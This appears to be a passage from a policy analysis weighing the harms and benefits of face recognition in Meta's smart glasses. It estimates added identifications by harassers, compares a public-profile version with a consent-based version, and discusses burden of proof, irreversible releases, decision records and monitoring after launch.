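The feature's success rate is the most doubtful of these figures. Kaspersky reports that the software Meta licensed can handle up to 10 million faceprints. The United States has about 340 million people, so a phone that held the faceprints of 10 million random Americans would recognise a random passer-by at most 3% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives −50 for a diversion share of 0.1 and −1,650 for 0.9. Both results are negative, so the feature appears to protect people.

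It probably wouldn't, because Meta could choose the faces by location, and 10 million faceprints would cover most adults in all but the largest metropolitan areas. The negative figures are also based on the assumption that a harasser who gets no match gives up. If harassers who would have used the existing route turn to it when the feature fails, the feature adds 144 identifications a month at a diversion share of 0.1 and 96 at 0.9. Under the original 80% success rate, the same correction raises the added harm from 3,800 to 3,840 at a diversion share of 0.1 and from 2,200 to 2,560 at 0.9.

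The harm per identification could also differ, because the students' method produced home addresses and the feature might show only a name and a profile. But anyone who learns the name can search the same public databases for the address, so a ratio as high as 2.2 seems unlikely.

### A version for people who have agreed

In the version Bosworth described, the glasses would recognise people who had introduced themselves to the wearer and people the wearer had added by saying, for example, "okay, this is David, remember this person". David may never have agreed to be added. A stricter version would add him only after he confirmed on his own phone.

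If that check works, the glasses find no match for a stranger who hasn't enrolled. Harassers then gain nothing from the feature, and those who already use face search engines keep using them, so the added harm is zero.

The check might not always work. The researcher who added a face by hand showed one way around it. A harasser could load names and photos from a company's staff page, then recognise the employees on the street outside. If harassers still make 5,000 attempts a month and one in 50 gets around the check, they will make 100 identifications. Four of these would have happened anyway if the diversion share is 0.1, and 36 if it is 0.9. The added harm is therefore 96 or 64 identifications a month, one-fortieth of the corrected figures for the public-profile version.

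Enrolment brings a different harm, which the company should assess separately. A woman may agree to be enrolled while she is in a relationship and forget to withdraw after she leaves. Her former partner's glasses could then identify her in a crowd. Enrolments should therefore expire unless both people renew them. Intertwixt's *Can I recognize you with these glasses?* also raises the question of whether recognition should work only at certain times and places.

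The glasses would still have to scan people who never enrolled, to check whether they match someone who did. The app should delete those faces at once instead of keeping them as "Pending". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, warned the Federal Trade Commission that Meta itself might still use the feature to track the public, even if it limits what wearers can see. Keeping every faceprint on the phone would answer that concern if outside experts could confirm that nothing reached Meta.

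The stricter version is also less useful to some of the people it is meant to help. For example, someone with a memory problem may most need reminding about a new neighbour who has never enrolled.

### Five possible decisions

| Decision | What it would mean here | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The glasses identify anyone with a public profile | Tests show that the added harm is small |
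| Release with limits | The glasses identify only people who have agreed | Testers have tried to break the limits and mostly failed |
| Trial with a small group | A few hundred blind volunteers use the limited version for three months | The benefits are uncertain and bystanders face little risk |
| Delay | Nobody gets the feature until a named test is finished | One missing result could change the decision |
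| Refuse | The company drops the feature and says so | The harm is serious, and a safer version offers most of the benefit |

Based on the figures above, Meta should refuse the public-profile version and run a trial of the version that requires agreement. In April, 75 organisations went further in a letter published by ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), urging Meta to halt and publicly disavow all its plans for face recognition in its glasses. One argument for their position is that Meta could later turn the version that requires agreement into the public-profile version by changing the database, without selling new hardware. A public promise not to do so, with outside checks of the app, would reduce that risk but wouldn't remove it.

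A delay needs an end date and a specific test for deciding whether to launch. Without them, it can become a refusal that nobody has to defend, or a wait until critics are distracted. An internal Meta memo, quoted in the March letter to Mark Zuckerberg, recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment" because critics would be busy elsewhere.

A trial can measure benefits and false matches, but it will provide little evidence about rare misuse. If 500 volunteers use the feature for three months and nobody misuses it, the true rate could still be about one attempt per 500 wearers a month, twice the rate assumed above. With 5 million wearers, that would mean 10,000 attempts a month. Blind people who volunteer for a trial are also unlikely to resemble harassers.

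### How to weigh the benefits

The company should judge each broader version by the benefits and harms it adds to the next narrower one. If it compares the public-profile version with having no feature, the benefits to blind users may seem to justify all of it. Compared with the version that requires agreement, the public-profile version mainly lets users learn strangers' names and is somewhat more convenient for people who don't want to enrol their friends. It also adds more than 2,000 identifications by harassers a month.

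At 2,200 to 3,800 added identifications a month among 5 million wearers, harassers identify one extra person each month for every 1,300 to 2,300 wearers. The people making the decision can then ask whether those wearers gain enough from knowing strangers' names to justify that extra identification.

Adding up benefits and harms can hide who is harmed. Wearers choose to use the glasses and benefit from them, but the people they identify do neither. In a simple sum, a small convenience for millions of wearers could outweigh serious harm to a few thousand strangers. A limit on harm to bystanders should therefore apply however large the benefits are.

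### Who should have to prove what

The company should have to show that the feature is acceptable before launch, as US tobacco law requires of the makers of new tobacco products. The company can run the tests, and it decides when to release the feature. If a stranger identifies a woman on the street, she usually can't find out which tool he used, so she is in a poor position to prove that the feature harmed her.

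Writing for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that policymakers should use existing laws against misuse and pass a general federal privacy law instead of restricting one technology. This has some force, because a ban on face recognition in glasses would also take it away from blind people. But a law against harassment usually applies only after someone has been harassed, and the victim may not know who did it or how that person learned her name.

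Bosworth has compared the worry about smart glasses with the early controversy over camera phones, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks Social Learning Can Fix Smart Glasses Privacy Problems*. People did get used to camera phones, but a photo of a stranger doesn't come with her name, which face identification can supply. People can also get used to a product that still does harm.

The company should have to show, as in an equivalence test, that the high end of its range for added identifications falls below a limit that someone outside the product team set in advance. It shouldn't have to prove that there is no risk, because no feature could pass. Suppose the limit is 200 added identifications a month. The public-profile version fails at every diversion share in the table. The version that requires agreement passes, with 64 to 96 a month, and would still pass if one attempt in 25 got around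 the check. Once the company has shown that this version passes, anyone who wants to block it should have to name a harm the tests missed.

### Why irreversible releases need stronger evidence

Meta removed its code within two days of WIRED's report, which shows how quickly a company can withdraw a feature from an app. But an update can't delete copies of the old app that people have saved, or undo a harasser's knowledge of a name and address they may already have learned. Stolen faceprints are a particular problem because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

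A company needs less evidence to release a feature if it can withdraw it later. Suppose it plans to offer a feature for two years. If the release goes well, the feature does 4 units of net good a month, or 96 in total. If it goes badly, the feature does 10 units of net harm a month. A company that can't withdraw it would cause 240 units of harm, so the release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 29%. A company that could detect the problem and stop after two months would cause only 20 units, so the release would be worthwhile on average if that chance were below 83%.

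The second threshold is too lenient a rule for real launches, because people would still suffer the 20 units of harm, some of which may be permanent. It also depends on the company noticing the problem within two months.

Before launch, the company should list which effects it could undo and how fast. It could switch off the glasses' alerts in a day and delete faceprints from most phones within weeks, but it could not make people forget names they had already learned. It should account for that last effect when it sets the limit on added identifications.

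### The written record

The company should write down its reasons before launch, so that later readers can tell what it knew at the time. The table gives a short, invented example of such a record for the version that requires agreement.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | A stranger identifies someone in public in order to harass them |
| Baseline | Today's glasses, phones and face search engines, without the feature; also the tools of 2023, before the students' demonstration |
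| Evidence | Timed tests of both routes, attacks on the agreement check and a trial with blind users |
| Ranges | Diversion share of 0.1 to 0.9; 64 to 96 added identifications a month if one wearer in 1,000 tries, and 640 to 960 if one in 100 does |
| Dissent | One engineer expects pressure to add public profiles within a year and would refuse the feature |
| Reopen the decision if | More than one attempt in 25 gets around the check, more than one wearer in 500 tries it, or anyone proposes a larger database |

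The ranges show that the decision depends heavily on an unmeasured misuse rate. If one wearer in 100 tried to identify strangers, the feature would exceed the limit of 200 several times over. A record that gave only the figure of 64 to 96 would hide this dependence.

People who disagree should write their own entries, with their own estimates. A later reader can't tell from a manager's summary such as "some concerns were raised" whether the critics were right.

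Such a record would be better if it answered the questions in the senators' March letter. They asked how Meta would get consent from everyone its glasses captured, how long it would keep biometric data, whether it tested accuracy across demographic groups, and whether it would share data with the police. In October, Wyden and Markey wrote that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before it launched its first glasses in 2021 and went ahead anyway. A useful record would state what the company did about each risk it had identified and why it thought that was enough.

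### Monitoring after launch

Complaints alone would be a poor way to detect harm. If the feature adds 64 to 96 identifications a month and 2% of the victims report them, the company will get one or two reports a month. Most victims won't know that glasses were involved, and many won't have an account to complain through. The company should accept reports from people who don't use its products, but it shouldn't treat a low number of complaints as evidence that the feature is safe.

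Keeping faceprints on the phone prevents Meta from seeing whom a wearer recognises, which protects bystanders but makes misuse harder to detect. Meta could still get some warning, without receiving any faces, by counting altered copies of the app, sudden additions of hundreds of faces, and requests for agreement that people refuse or report. Testers should also repeat their attacks on the agreement check after every major update.

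To tell new misuse from misuse that would otherwise have happened with other tools, the company also needs to know how often those tools are misused. It could release the feature in some regions first and ask police forces and victims' helplines in all regions to record whether a harasser had identified the victim from her face and, if so, with which tool.

| Misuse of the feature | Misuse of other tools, compared with regions without the feature | Likely explanation |
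|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | Most of the misuse is new |
| Rises | Falls by about the same number | Most of the misuse is diverted |
| Rises | Also rises | People use the tools together, or the feature has given them the idea |

Failed attempts rarely reach the police, so these records would show the diversion share among successful uses rather than among all attempts. With only a few dozen cases, that estimate would be very uncertain, and the difference in total identifications between regions would be a better guide.

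### Signs of a poor assessment

A regulator or journalist who reads a company's assessment can look for several warning signs:

- The company chose its comparison after it knew the result. A dated record of the baseline would show this.
- It describes the harm too broadly, for example as "loss of privacy".
- The existing route is one that ordinary harassers can't use, such as software sold only to governments.
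- It cites benefits to blind users in support of a version that goes well beyond what they asked for.
- It gives one diversion share without a range, or bases it on what the most determined offenders would do.
- It reports that a small trial found no misuse, without saying how much misuse the trial could have missed.
- It counts a safeguard as fully effective although nobody outside the product team has tried to get around it.
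- It names no finding that would have led the company to delay or refuse the feature.
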